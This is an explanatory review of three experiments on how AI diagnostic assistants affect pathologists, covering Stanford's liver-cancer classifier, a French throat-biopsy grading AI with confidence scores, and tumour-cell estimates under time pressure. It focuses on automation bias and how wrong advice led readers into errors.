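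To use the assistant, a pathologist examined the slide in a viewer, cropped one or more tumour regions about half a millimetre across and uploaded them to a website. Within seconds, the website showed a probability for each cancer and a heatmap of the areas most consistent with each. The software made the heatmap brighter when the probability was higher, so a confident mistake came with a bright heatmap, which was unlikely to make the pathologist suspect an error. The researchers chose uploads over automatic whole-slide analysis partly because most laboratories have no slide scanner, and a microscope with a camera would be enough.

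The preprint and the published paper appear to differ on the size of the training patches. In the published paper, Kiani and colleagues give a width of 128 micrometres, a quarter of the width of the uploaded regions. In the preprint, Uyumazturk and colleagues say the patches were sampled at tenfold magnification, which would make them about as wide as the uploads. If the published figure is right and the software shrank each upload to fit the network, cells would have looked about a quarter as wide as they did in training, which could account for some of the assistant's mistakes.

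### Eighty slides, read twice

The experiment used one slide from each of 80 Stanford patients, 40 with hepatocellular carcinoma and 40 with cholangiocarcinoma. The researchers drew them at random from 250 patients with the first cancer and 74 with the second who had surgery between 2011 and 2017. To set the reference diagnosis, a liver specialist reviewed each patient's stained slides, pathology report, scans and other results. She agreed with the original diagnosis in every case.

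In this crossover experiment, each pathologist read the slides in eight blocks of ten, alternating between blocks with the assistant and blocks without it, in a randomly assigned order. After a washout of at least two weeks, everyone read the same slides in the same order with the conditions swapped. Before each session, they practised on four other slides whose diagnoses they already knew. Eleven pathologists each read 80 slides under both conditions, for a total of 880 readings with assistance and 880 without.

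The two-week gap between readings met the College of American Pathologists' recommendation but was half as long as the FDA advises for radiology software. A pathologist who remembered a slide might also have remembered the assistant's classification of it, which would have influenced her unassisted answer. This would make the assistant's effect look smaller than it was.

### A small overall gain

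The pathologists were right in 790 of 880 readings without the assistant (89.8%) and in 804 of 880 with it (91.4%). Kiani and colleagues summarised the change as an odds ratio, the odds of a right diagnosis with assistance divided by the odds without it, so a ratio above 1 means that assistance helped. The odds were about 8.8 to 1 without the assistant (790 to 90) and about 10.6 to 1 with it (804 to 76), which gives a ratio of 1.21.

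The published figure is 1.281 because the researchers used a regression that adjusts for differences in pathologists' skill and slides' difficulty. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.882 to 1.862, ranges from slight harm to considerable benefit, so the overall difference was not statistically significant.

| Group | Pathologists | Right alone | Right with the assistant | Change in right readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
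| Gastrointestinal specialists | 3 | 227 of 240 (94.6%) | 231 of 240 (96.3%) | +4 |
| Specialists in other areas | 3 | 202 of 240 (84.2%) | 209 of 240 (87.1%) | +7 |
| Trainees | 3 | 206 of 240 (85.8%) | 215 of 240 (89.6%) | +9 |
| Not otherwise classified | 2 | 155 of 160 (96.9%) | 149 of 160 (93.1%) | −6 |

Three of the four groups improved with the assistant. The fourth consisted of two pathologists who did not fit the definitions of the other groups. Both had been in independent practice for one year, one in skin pathology and the other in cytology and head and neck pathology, and both had recently seen these liver cancers during general training. Without the assistant, they were the most accurate group, ahead of even the gastrointestinal specialists, but their errors rose from 5 to 11 when they used it.

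When Kiani and colleagues left out these two pathologists, the odds ratio for the other nine was 1.499 (1.007 to 2.230), just significant (p = 0.045). Those nine were right in 655 of 720 readings with help and 635 of 720 without. Kiani and colleagues present this as a sensitivity analysis. There is a case for it because the nine belong to clear categories, so their result indicates which kinds of pathologist might benefit.

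But the subset result is weak evidence. There is no reason to consider the two excluded pathologists' readings less valid, and someone recently out of general training could well be on duty for the out-of-hours consultations that the researchers had in mind. There are 55 ways to leave two people out of 11, and leaving out a pair who did worse with help is bound to improve the average for the rest. Even with those two left out, the interval barely excludes no effect. The main text of the 2019 preprint has no separate result for the nine and concludes that overall accuracy did not improve.

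The two pathologists' losses are also weak evidence. Six extra errors in 160 readings could be due to chance, and the two made so few mistakes on their own that no assistant could have helped them much. The fairest summary is the result for all 11 readers, a gain of 14 correct diagnoses in 880, which may also be due to chance.

### Right and wrong advice

The small average effect combines two large, opposite effects. Kiani and colleagues split the readings by whether the assistant was right, and compared each assisted reading with the same pathologist's unassisted reading of the same slide. When the assistant was right, the odds ratio for a correct diagnosis was 4.289 (2.360 to 7.794). When it was wrong, the odds ratio was 0.253 (0.126 to 0.507), so the odds of a correct diagnosis fell to about a quarter of their unassisted level.

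These ratios are nearly reciprocals, since 1 divided by 0.253 is about 4, but they correspond to very different numbers of diagnoses. The paper does not report the counts for right and wrong advice, so the following table reconstructs them. The two regressions used 1,482 and 278 readings. Half of each were assisted, so the assistant was right in 741 assisted readings and wrong in 139. The remaining figures are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages and confidence intervals for each tumour grade. The assisted counts add up to 804, as they should, so they are probably exact or very close.

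| Tumour grade | Right with right advice | Right with wrong advice | Right alone, all readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (well or moderately differentiated) | 654 of 666 (98.2%) | 68 of 104 (65.4%) | 706 of 770 (91.7%) |
| 3 (poorly differentiated) | 71 of 75 (94.7%) | 11 of 35 (31%) | 84 of 110 (76%) |
| All | 725 of 741 (97.8%) | 79 of 139 (56.8%) | 790 of 880 (89.8%) |

The table doesn't give the pathologists' unassisted accuracy on the 139 readings in which the assistant was wrong, but the odds ratios imply that they would have been right alone in roughly 115 of them, or 83%. By the same method, they would have been right alone in about 675 of the other 741, or 91%. By these estimates, correct advice added about 50 correct diagnoses and wrong advice removed about 36, leaving the observed net gain of 14. The estimates of 50 and 36 are probably somewhat too high, because odds ratios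 that compare the same person on the same slide tend to be further from 1 than ratios calculated from simple totals.

The assistant was right more than five times as often as it was wrong, but its advice corrected only slightly more errors than it caused. When the advice was right, the pathologists would usually have been right without it, so it could correct only about 66 errors. When the advice was wrong, it could mislead them in about 115 readings that they would otherwise have gotten right.

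By these estimates, wrong advice led the pathologists to miss about 30% of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. That is closer to the 39% in the German melanoma experiment, which also offered only two diagnoses, than to the roughly 10% in Vienna. Uyumazturk and colleagues suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer given.

Kiani and colleagues report that both effects held at every level of experience, and warn that wrong predictions can mislead even specialists. The regression adjusted for experience, but the paper's methods describe no separate estimate for each group. The totals suggest that specialists resisted wrong advice better. The three gastrointestinal specialists made only nine errors in all their assisted readings. If they received a proportionate share of the wrong advice, about 38 readings, they followed it at most nine times, or 24%. The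 11 pathologists together were wrong in 60 of 139 such readings, or 43%.

### Difficult tumours

The assistant was wrong in 35 of the 110 readings of grade 3 tumours (32%), but in only 104 of the 770 readings of grades 1 and 2 (14%). The pathologists working alone also erred more often on grade 3 tumours, misclassifying 24% of them compared with 8% of the others. A poorly differentiated tumour has lost many of the features that both a person and a network would use to classify it.

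On grade 3 tumours, the pathologists were right in 76% of all 110 unassisted readings, but in only 31% of the 35 assisted readings where the network was wrong. Wrong advice may not account for the whole difference of 45 percentage points, because the cases the network got wrong were presumably harder than average for people too.

In an extreme case, the pathologists' 84 correct unassisted diagnoses of grade 3 tumours would include all 75 readings in which the assistant was later right. That would leave nine correct diagnoses in the other 35 readings, or 26%, which is lower than the 31% they achieved with wrong advice. This split is very unlikely, but the two percentages alone do not rule out the possibility that wrong advice did no harm on these tumours. The odds ratio of 0.253 is better evidence of harm because it compares like with like, although it covers all grades together.

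Kiani and colleagues suggest that the pathologists relied more on the assistant when a case was difficult, which would fit the behaviour of the unsure readers in Vienna. At Stanford, the pathologists gave the same wrong answer as the assistant in 24 of 35 readings of grade 3 tumours, compared with 36 of 104 readings of easier tumours. But some of the 24 would have been wrong anyway, and all 24 came from just ten slides, so one or two unusual tumours could have strongly affected the result.

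Even so, 36 of the 60 wrong diagnoses that followed wrong advice were on the easier tumours, grades 1 and 2, because these were seven times as common as the harder ones. A warning to distrust the assistant on difficult cases would not have applied to those 36.

### Advice that depended on the patch

Each pathologist chose which patches to upload, so two pathologists could receive opposite advice on the same slide. To decide whether the assistant was right, the researchers averaged its probabilities over all the patches a pathologist uploaded from a slide, and took the cancer with an average above 50% as its diagnosis. Suppose a pathologist uploads two patches from a hepatocellular carcinoma, and the assistant gives that diagnosis a probability of 80% on the first and 10% on the second. The average is 45%, so the advice counts as wrong, even though the assistant was right about the first patch.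 Some of the 139 readings with "wrong advice" may therefore have involved mixed signals, which are easier to resist than a clear error.

Letting pathologists choose the patch also makes it harder to prove that wrong advice caused their wrong diagnoses. A pathologist who concentrates on an atypical part of the tumour may misread it herself and also upload it to the assistant, which misclassifies it too. Her error would then seem to result from the wrong advice, although the choice of patch led to both. Comparing her assisted and unassisted diagnoses of the same slide controls for her skill and the slide's difficulty, but not for a lapse that occurred only in the assisted session. An experiment with planted errors avoids this problem by randomly assigning who receives wrong advice. The Stanford effect is so large that such lapses are unlikely to explain all of it, but they may have contributed.

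Kiani and colleagues were surprised that the assistant improved accuracy, since it was less accurate alone than the pathologists were alone. They suggest that the pathologists may have chosen patches carelessly when a diagnosis seemed obvious, because the experiment required them to upload something. This would have made the assistant look less accurate than it was, and its mistakes on those slides would have been easy to ignore. They also point out that the assistant received only a few patches while the pathologist saw the whole slide, so each might detect something the other missed. Both explanations are plausible, but the improvement over the pathologists alone is significant only for the nine pathologists.

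### Distance from practice

The pathologists worked without the patient's history, scans, blood tests or any extra stains. In a hospital, a high level of alpha-fetoprotein in the blood would have pointed to hepatocellular carcinoma, and a stain for a liver marker could have exposed a wrong suggestion. The experiment therefore probably overstates how often such an error would reach the final diagnosis. These checks would help least with poorly differentiated tumours, where stains are less dependable and the assistant was wrong most often. In a consultation during surgery, there may be no time for extra stains.

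The experiment used equal numbers of the two cancers, which made the assistant's answers more balanced than they would be in practice. Hepatocellular carcinoma is nearly five times as common, so of 100 patients with one or the other, about 82 would have it. If the assistant were right 84.2% of the time for both cancers, it would label about 28 of the 100 as cholangiocarcinoma, and 13 of those labels would be wrong. A cholangiocarcinoma label would therefore be right only 53% of the time, compared with 96% for a hepatocellular carcinoma label. A pathologist who trusted both labels equally would be misled mainly towards cholangiocarcinoma, the cancer that makes a transplant less likely.

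All 11 pathologists and all 80 slides came from one hospital, but Boppana, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026) still single out the experiment in their review, *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, as unusually clear evidence that an AI assistant can worsen a liver pathologist's diagnoses as well as improve them. They found little prospective research since the experiment on how pathologists behave when such tools fail.

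The researchers also left out combined tumours, which contain both cancers. According to *From organelles to therapy*, a 2026 article on these tumours, the two parts can merge with no visible boundary, and the zone between them may carry the markers of both. An assistant that works from chosen patches is poorly suited to these tumours, because a pathologist who uploads only the hepatocellular part could get a confident answer that classifies the patch correctly but misdiagnoses the patient. The assistant also could not recognise a cancer that had spread to the liver from elsewhere, because it could only choose between two diagnoses.

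Later classifiers cover more of these possibilities. Jang, Go and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning for the Pathologic Diagnosis of Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, added bowel cancer that has spread to the liver and reported high accuracy on whole-slide images. *Primary liver cancer classification from routine tumour biopsy* (2024) included combined tumours and used biopsies, the samples a doctor has before deciding on treatment. The network found no features specific to combined tumours, but it could identify areas of each cancer type in the same slide, which may help a pathologist recognise that both are present.

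## Missed throat cancers and ignored confidence scores

The Stanford assistant showed pathologists a probability for each cancer but did not flag doubtful answers. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) gave eight French pathologists an AI that graded biopsies from the larynx (the voice box) and lower throat, and labelled each prediction as high or low confidence. The pathologists missed fewer carcinomas with the AI than without it. But in five readings, a pathologist missed a carcinoma that they had recognised when working alone. Each time, the AI's prediction was wrong and labelled low confidence.

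### The four grades

The pathologists graded each slide as non-dysplastic (normal or harmless), low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia is abnormal growth confined to the surface layer of the throat's lining. It becomes invasive carcinoma when abnormal cells break through the base of that layer into the tissue below.

The two grades of dysplasia differ mainly in how far up the surface layer the abnormality reaches, and even specialists have trouble with the boundary. The World Health Organization's 2017 classification put the boundary a third of the way up. *European Laryngological Society position paper on laryngeal dysplasia Part II* (Eckel, Simo and colleagues, 2020) calls this an error and corrects it to half. The classification also moved moderate dysplasia into the high-grade category, as *Moderate Laryngeal Dysplasia in the Context of Classification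 Systems* (Mueller‐Diesing, Stöth and colleagues, 2025) explains. No special stain can settle a doubtful case. The samples are small, and a slanting cut through the surface layer can make it hard to see whether cells have crossed its base.

Missing a carcinoma does more harm when the pathologist gives it a lower grade. Surgeons usually treat dysplasia and early carcinoma with the same kind of laser surgery through the mouth, according to Eckel and colleagues. They cite a recommendation of five years' follow-up for severe dysplasia, but a minimum of only six months for low-grade dysplasia without other risk factors. The recommendations differ partly because severe dysplasia turns into cancer more often. *Phonosurgical Treatment of Laryngeal Leukoplakia and Dysplasia* cites a pooled analysis in which 30.4% of severe cases became cancer, compared with 10.6% of mild or moderate cases. If a pathologist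 mistakes an early carcinoma for high-grade dysplasia, the patient will therefore probably still have surgery and years of check-ups. If the pathologist calls it low-grade dysplasia or normal, the cancer may grow unnoticed, and late diagnosis is associated with worse survival.

The AI's developers took these differences into account when they trained it. In *Simple and Efficient Confidence Score for Grading Whole Slide Images* (Lubrano, Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, 2023), they give the severity score for each mistake, from 0 (none) to 1 (worst):

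| True grade | Called non-dysplastic | Called low-grade | Called high-grade | Called carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-dysplastic | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Low-grade dysplasia | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| High-grade dysplasia | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Carcinoma | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

Experts drew up these scores for a competition on cervical biopsies, so they are only a rough guide to harm in the throat.

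### How the confidence score works

For each slide, the network estimates the risk of choosing each grade and predicts the grade with the lowest risk. The software then converts the four risks into probabilities and subtracts the second-highest from the highest:

probability of a grade = e^(−risk of that grade) / sum of e^(−risk) over all four grades

confidence = highest probability − second-highest probability

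Suppose the risks are 3.0 for non-dysplastic tissue, 1.5 for low-grade dysplasia, 0.2 for high-grade dysplasia and 0.5 for carcinoma. The probabilities are then 3%, 13%, 48% and 36%. The prediction is high-grade dysplasia, with a confidence of 12%.

The pathologists saw the slide, the predicted grade and the model's confidence, shown as a percentage and labelled "high" or "low". They could also switch on a heatmap. *Evaluating AI-Assistance for Pathologists in Diagnosing and Grading Laryngeal Lesions*, a 2023 preprint of the same trial by Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, gives the cutoff between the two labels as 50%. The score separated right predictions from wrong ones well, averaging 85% for right predictions and 29% for wrong ones.

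However, the display left out the second most probable grade. In the invented example, the pathologist would see "high-grade dysplasia", 12% and "low", but not that carcinoma was a close second. She might also mistake the 12% for the probability that the diagnosis was right, which the network estimated at 48%.

Showing the network's second choice would not always have helped. In an earlier test by Lubrano and colleagues, the two most probable grades on the least certain slides were always adjacent. If that pattern held and the network classified a carcinoma as low-grade dysplasia, its second choice would have been non-dysplastic tissue or high-grade dysplasia. A low confidence score can therefore indicate that the grade is doubtful without suggesting cancer.

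### Fewer missed carcinomas

In this crossover trial, pathologists read 115 slides with and without the AI, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The researchers randomized which session came first for each pathologist and renamed the slides between sessions. According to the preprint, the eight readers were two final-year residents, three head and neck specialists and three pathologists who did not routinely work in that field. The published paper's description adds up to only seven. Two other specialists had set the reference diagnoses by reviewing the slides separately and then discussing any disagreements.

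Carcinoma was present on 39 slides, which gave 312 readings in each condition. The pathologists' sensitivity, the share of carcinomas they recognised, rose from 82.7% to 88.8%, so the number they missed fell from about 54 to 35. False diagnoses of carcinoma also fell, from about 36 to 32 in the 608 readings of slides without it, so the higher sensitivity did not come from diagnosing cancer more freely.

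The gain in sensitivity is less certain than the published p-value of 0.029 suggests, because the researchers used a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.058, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. Sensitivity for dysplasia was practically the same with and without the AI, at about 44% for low-grade and 61% for high-grade lesions with assistance.

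Agreement between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.616 to 0.736 on weighted kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and that counts small disagreements less than large ones. Some of that rise would be expected whenever everyone sees the same advice, even if the advice is wrong. But agreement with the reference diagnoses also rose, from 0.675 to 0.73, and shared mistakes would have lowered it.

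### Six slides with wrong advice

The AI missed the carcinoma on six of the 39 slides, so 48 assisted readings came with wrong advice. The pathologists missed the carcinoma in 19 of those readings (40%), compared with about 16 of the 264 readings in which the AI had recognised it (6%). All six slides had low confidence scores and were difficult. Several had been cut at a slant, one had crushed tissue and another had a carcinoma growing beneath a normal-looking surface.

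Of the 19 misses, the AI induced only five, which were spread over four slides. In the other 14, the pathologist had also missed the carcinoma when working alone, though Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues describe all 19 as induced by the AI.

These numbers give a lower limit for the share of right answers that the pathologists gave up when the advice was wrong. They recognised the carcinoma in 29 of the 48 readings despite the wrong advice, and in five others they gave up a right answer. If they had also recognised all 29 alone, they started with 34 right answers and gave up 15% of them. The share was higher if they had missed some of the 29 alone. The estimate for the Stanford pathologists was about 30%. Some or all of the five reversals could be ordinary inconsistency, since pathologists often contradict themselves when they regrade such lesions and these slides were among the hardest.

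The benefit for carcinoma was larger than the harm. Misses fell by 19 overall despite the five new ones, so at least 24 readings must have changed from a miss to a correct diagnosis. The benefit is still larger when errors are weighted by severity. The five new misses would add up to at most 5, using the maximum score of 1.0 for each. The 24 corrections would add up to at least 7.2, using 0.3 for each, the lowest score for a missed carcinoma.

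### Specialists and less experienced readers

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that the less experienced pathologists relied on the wrong predictions too uncritically, while the specialists kept more of their own judgement. They support this with the answers of four readers:

| Reader | AI's prediction for the carcinoma | Reader's assisted diagnosis | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck specialist (reviewer 6) | High-grade dysplasia | High-grade dysplasia | 0.3 |
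| Head and neck specialist (reviewer 7) | Low-grade dysplasia | High-grade dysplasia | 0.3 |
| Recently qualified pathologist (reviewer 1) | Low-grade or non-dysplastic | Same as the AI | 0.7 or 1.0 |
| Non-specialist (reviewer 5) | Low-grade or non-dysplastic | Same as the AI | 0.7 or 1.0 |

The specialists' errors were less dangerous, but reviewer 6 followed the AI just as reviewers 1 and 5 did, and that error was milder because the AI's was. Only reviewer 7 departed from the advice, and one pathologist's resistance is very little evidence about specialists in general. A fair comparison would need many more slides on which both groups received the same wrong prediction. The two less experienced readers also differed, since one was new to practice and the other worked outside the field.

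Less experienced pathologists may well be more vulnerable. In the preprint, they also gained more from the AI, which brought residents and non-specialists up to the level of the specialists, who hardly improved. But evidence from other studies is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), found that examiners' responses to wrong guidance did not differ significantly by expertise. In the Vienna study, too, readers at every level of experience were susceptible.

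### Did the pathologists ignore the score?

The trial's preprint and published paper interpret the same result in opposite ways. When the AI's confidence was high, the pathologists' agreement with the reference diagnoses rose from 0.731 without assistance to 0.809 with it. When the AI's confidence was low, agreement barely changed, from 0.522 to 0.533. The preprint takes this as a sign that pathologists disregarded low-confidence predictions. The published paper, looking at the missed carcinomas, concludes that the non-specialists did not take the confidence score into account.

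An unchanged average could hide corrections and induced errors that cancelled out, as they nearly did at Stanford. But the AI alone reached an agreement of only 0.275 on the low-confidence slides. If the pathologists had generally followed it there, their agreement should have dropped well below 0.522. The preprint is therefore probably right about most readings, with induced errors as exceptions. It is unclear whether the confidence score was responsible, because no group saw the predictions without it. The pathologists may have rejected poor predictions because they looked wrong.

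Pathologists did not always follow high confidence scores either. The paper reports 15 misses in which the AI had correctly predicted carcinoma, 12 of them with high confidence. In all 15, the pathologist chose high-grade dysplasia instead. This under-reliance accounted for more missed carcinomas than the five induced errors, though these misses were of the mildest kind.

The pathologists also overruled the AI, this time correctly, on three slides of high-grade dysplasia that it had classified as carcinoma, two of them with high confidence. Because they chose high-grade dysplasia over carcinoma both when they were right and when they were wrong, these corrections may reflect caution about diagnosing invasion as much as skill at spotting the AI's errors.

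In a small experiment with blood cells, showing a score also did not always prevent over-reliance. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026), five medical experts saw the AI's predictions with uncertainty scores and agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Half of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the score was misleading in those cases. This experiment had no group without scores either.

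Such a warning is also of little help when people struggle with the same cases as the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, yet made no better decisions, because they and the AI found the same cases hard. The throat biopsies follow this pattern. Lubrano and colleagues found that the AI was less confident on slides where the two reference pathologists had initially disagreed. A pathologist who responds to a low score by relying on her own judgement therefore does so where that judgement is least reliable. Had the readers ignored the AI on the six slides, they would still have missed the 14 carcinomas that they missed both with and without it.

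### Alerts, training and withheld advice

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions, which would be harder to overlook than a label. They did not test it, and it might appear too often. In the earlier test by Lubrano and colleagues, average confidence on low-grade slides was 42%, below the trial's cutoff. Pathologists who kept seeing the alert on routine cases could soon learn to dismiss it.

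An alert would be more useful if it led to a further check. Lubrano and colleagues suggest asking for a second opinion on slides with an alert, which could also catch carcinomas that the first pathologist would have missed without AI. In a hospital, unlike in the trial, the pathologist could also examine other slides from the same sample and would know something of the patient's history.

The other proposal is training in the limits of AI. All eight pathologists had already received a video tutorial and a written guide, which the researchers consider insufficient for the less experienced. They acknowledge that they could not show whether more training would help, which would require following young pathologists into their first years of practice. In the 2010 review of automation experiments, training did not prevent automation bias.

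A third option is to withhold doubtful advice. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of AI that answers questions about medical images, suggests showing recommendations only above a confidence threshold. In the French trial, this would have removed the wrong advice on all six slides. Pathologists would probably have lost little, because low-confidence predictions brought no detectable improvement on average. But six slides are too few to show that the AI's missed carcinomas will always have low scores, and these six came from the same hospital as the training slides. If the AI missed a carcinoma with high confidence, the software would still display the wrong grade, and the pathologist would have more reason to believe it.

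## Tumour cell estimates under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues, who counted 38 induced errors in 560 assisted readings, asked pathology professionals to estimate what percentage of the cells in a piece of tissue were tumour cells, sometimes against a countdown. Because the answer was a number, readers could move part of the way towards the AI's estimate, whereas the pathologists in the French throat trial could accept the AI's grade or choose a different one. The 2026 paper by Rosbach and colleagues extends a preprint on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), by analysing how far readers moved towards the AI's estimate.

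### Why laboratories need the percentage

Doctors choose some cancer drugs based on mutations in the tumour's DNA. A sample for a mutation test usually also contains immune and connective tissue cells, whose DNA dilutes the tumour's. If a quarter of the cells are tumour cells and each has the mutation on one of its two copies of a gene, only one copy in eight in the sample is abnormal. With fewer tumour cells, the test may miss the mutation, and the patient may go without a drug that would have helped. Overestimating the percentage of tumour cells is therefore dangerous and usually does more harm than underestimating it, although an underestimate may lead the laboratory to reject a usable sample.

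Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. They took it from Smits, Kummer and colleagues (2014), *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists*. *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Hatanaka, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) gives similar limits, generally 20% to 30%, for newer tests that examine many genes at once.

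Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye. Dufraing, van Krieken and colleagues (2019) stress in *Neoplastic cell percentage estimation in tissue samples for molecular oncology* that the tumour cell percentage refers to the number of nuclei, not the area they cover. A tumour cell contains about as much DNA as a lymphocyte (a small immune cell) but is larger and more conspicuous, so tissue that looks mostly cancerous may contain far fewer tumour cells than it seems to.

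Even experienced pathologists often misjudge the percentage of tumour cells. In a study by Smits and colleagues, nine pathologists made 72 estimates for lung tumour samples with less than 20% tumour cells, and 27 of those estimates would have passed the sample as sufficient. In a Japanese study by Hatanaka and colleagues, hospital pathologists differed from an expert panel by more than 20 percentage points on 41 of 204 samples. Five mutation tests failed in that study, all on samples that the panel had estimated at below 30% tumour cells. The hospital pathologists had estimated four of those five samples at 30% or more.

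### The readers, the images and the AI

The 28 readers were 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 image patches of breast and bowel cancer, first alone and then, after a two-week washout, with the AI. The patches came from three public collections with labels for individual cells, so the researchers could calculate a reference percentage for each patch.

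The AI was a working cell detector that located the cells in a patch, classified each as tumour or non-tumour and calculated the percentage of tumour cells. The researchers had trained it on only one of the three collections. Its estimates were highly accurate for about half of the patches and substantially too high or too low for the rest. Readers saw the percentage and one typical cell of each kind, and could switch on coloured dots that showed how the AI had classified the cells.

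For half of the patches in each round, a bar at the top of the screen counted down ten seconds. The researchers had calculated that entering an answer would take about seven seconds, but people who tested the system found that too short, so the researchers raised the limit to the average time of the fastest of these testers. The image blurred after three-quarters of the time, and readers could still answer after the countdown ended.

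### Average error and threshold decisions

With the AI, readers' estimates were closer to the reference. Averaged over both time conditions, their error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points, a statistically significant difference.

The result looks different when estimates are judged only by whether they fall on the correct side of 25%. In 67 of the 560 assisted readings, the reader switched to the AI's side of this cutoff. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one.

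Average error can fall while such decisions get worse, because most changes in an estimate don't affect the decision. Suppose one patch contains 70% tumour cells and another 30%. A reader working alone estimates 40% and 32%, which are off by 30 and 2 points but both correctly above 25%. The AI estimates 66% and 14%, and she moves about halfway towards it each time, to 53% and 23%. Her average error falls from 16 points to 12. The improvement comes entirely from the first patch, where it doesn't change the decision. Her estimate for the second is now below 25%, which makes a usable sample look unusable.

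Most of the induced errors in the experiment were larger than the one in this example. The 38 final estimates differed from the reference by 23.6 points on average, about twice the average error of all assisted readings. The published counts do not separate overestimates from underestimates, so it is unclear how many of the 38 could have led to a missed mutation.

The 67 changes also don't show whether the AI made threshold decisions worse overall. Readers may also have moved to the opposite side of the threshold from the AI, either by abandoning a right answer it supported or by correcting a mistake it also made. The papers don't report these changes, so the total number of right decisions could have risen or fallen.

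The reported 7% rate of automation bias is a share of all 560 assisted readings. The rate must be higher among readings at risk, meaning those where the reader was right alone and the AI was wrong. The papers don't report that rate, but their figures allow a rough lower limit. If the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for all of the ten or so patches on which it made substantial errors, and every reader was right about them alone, 280 readings were at risk and the rate was 14%. Both assumptions are extreme. If the AI was on the wrong side for only five patches, and readers alone were right about them 80% of the time, 112 readings were at risk and the rate was 34%.

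Rosbach and colleagues note that 7% falls within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other medical specialties, and take this as a sign that automation bias is fairly robust across settings. This is weak evidence, because very different levels of susceptibility could produce the same 7%.

### Measuring how far readers moved

The number of threshold changes also misses much of the AI's influence. A reader who goes from 60% to 42% because the AI gave 20% has moved a long way without crossing 25%. Researchers who study how people take advice measure such movement as the weight of advice:

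weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a reader first says 40%, the AI says 20% and the reader's final answer is 30%, the weight is (30 − 40) / (20 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the reader kept her first estimate, 1 means she adopted the AI's estimate, and a negative weight means she moved away from it.

For most of their analysis, Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

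reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. In the example above, reliance is again 0.5. But if the reader had moved away from the AI's estimate, from 40% to 50%, her weight of advice would be −0.5 and her reliance would be 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, so she would still appear to have relied on the AI. Mean reliance in the experiment was 0.51, and some of that may come from changes in estimates that had nothing to do with the AI.

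The researchers also fitted a regression, which does take direction into account. It predicted the final estimate from the reader's first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's estimate, with a weight of 0.44, allowing for differences between readers. Leaving aside the equation's constant, a first estimate of 40% and AI advice of 20% give 0.55 × 40 + 0.44 × 20, or about 31%.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight given to the AI's estimate as anchoring. Their definition of anchoring includes any systematic shift towards the AI's estimate, even if it is a sensible response to good advice. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging them is a good strategy, and the AI's weight should be about 0.5. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. The AI's weight of 0.44, if the regression measured it correctly, therefore shows considerable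 influence, but not necessarily too much.

More worryingly, poor advice still seems to have influenced readers, though less than good advice did. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the reference than the reader's own first estimate, and 0.74 when it was closer.

### The effect of the countdown

| Measure | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
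| Mean error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Induced errors | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean distance of those errors from the reference | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Regression weight of the reader's own estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Regression weight of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Mean reliance | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The countdown did not change the number of induced errors, but the errors made under it were larger. Rosbach and colleagues attribute this to readers relying more on the AI when short of time, which is plausible because mean reliance rose significantly (p = 0.017). But they did not test the difference in error size, which is based on 19 estimates in each condition. These estimates varied so much that the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance. With so few induced errors, the experiment could also have missed a moderate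 change in their frequency.

The AI may have partly reduced the effect of time pressure on readers. Their average error rose under the countdown by 1.7 points when they worked alone and by 0.5 points with the AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance. A limit of ten seconds per image is also a poor substitute for time pressure in a hospital, which comes from the number of cases waiting and can wear a pathologist down over a whole day.

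More experienced readers relied on the AI slightly less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up the four experience bands, which ranged from under five years to over 15. Only two readers were in the lowest band, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners. Readers who were more confident in their unassisted answers also relied on the AI a little less, while greater confidence in assisted answers was associated with more reliance. In the second case, either could cause the other, since a reader may feel surer because she has adopted the AI's figure.

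### No second reading without AI

All 28 readers worked alone in the first round and with the AI in the second. Nobody did a second round without it, so the experiment can't show how many of the 38 induced errors and 29 corrections came from readers' ordinary inconsistency. Practice in the first round may also explain part of the improvement in average error.

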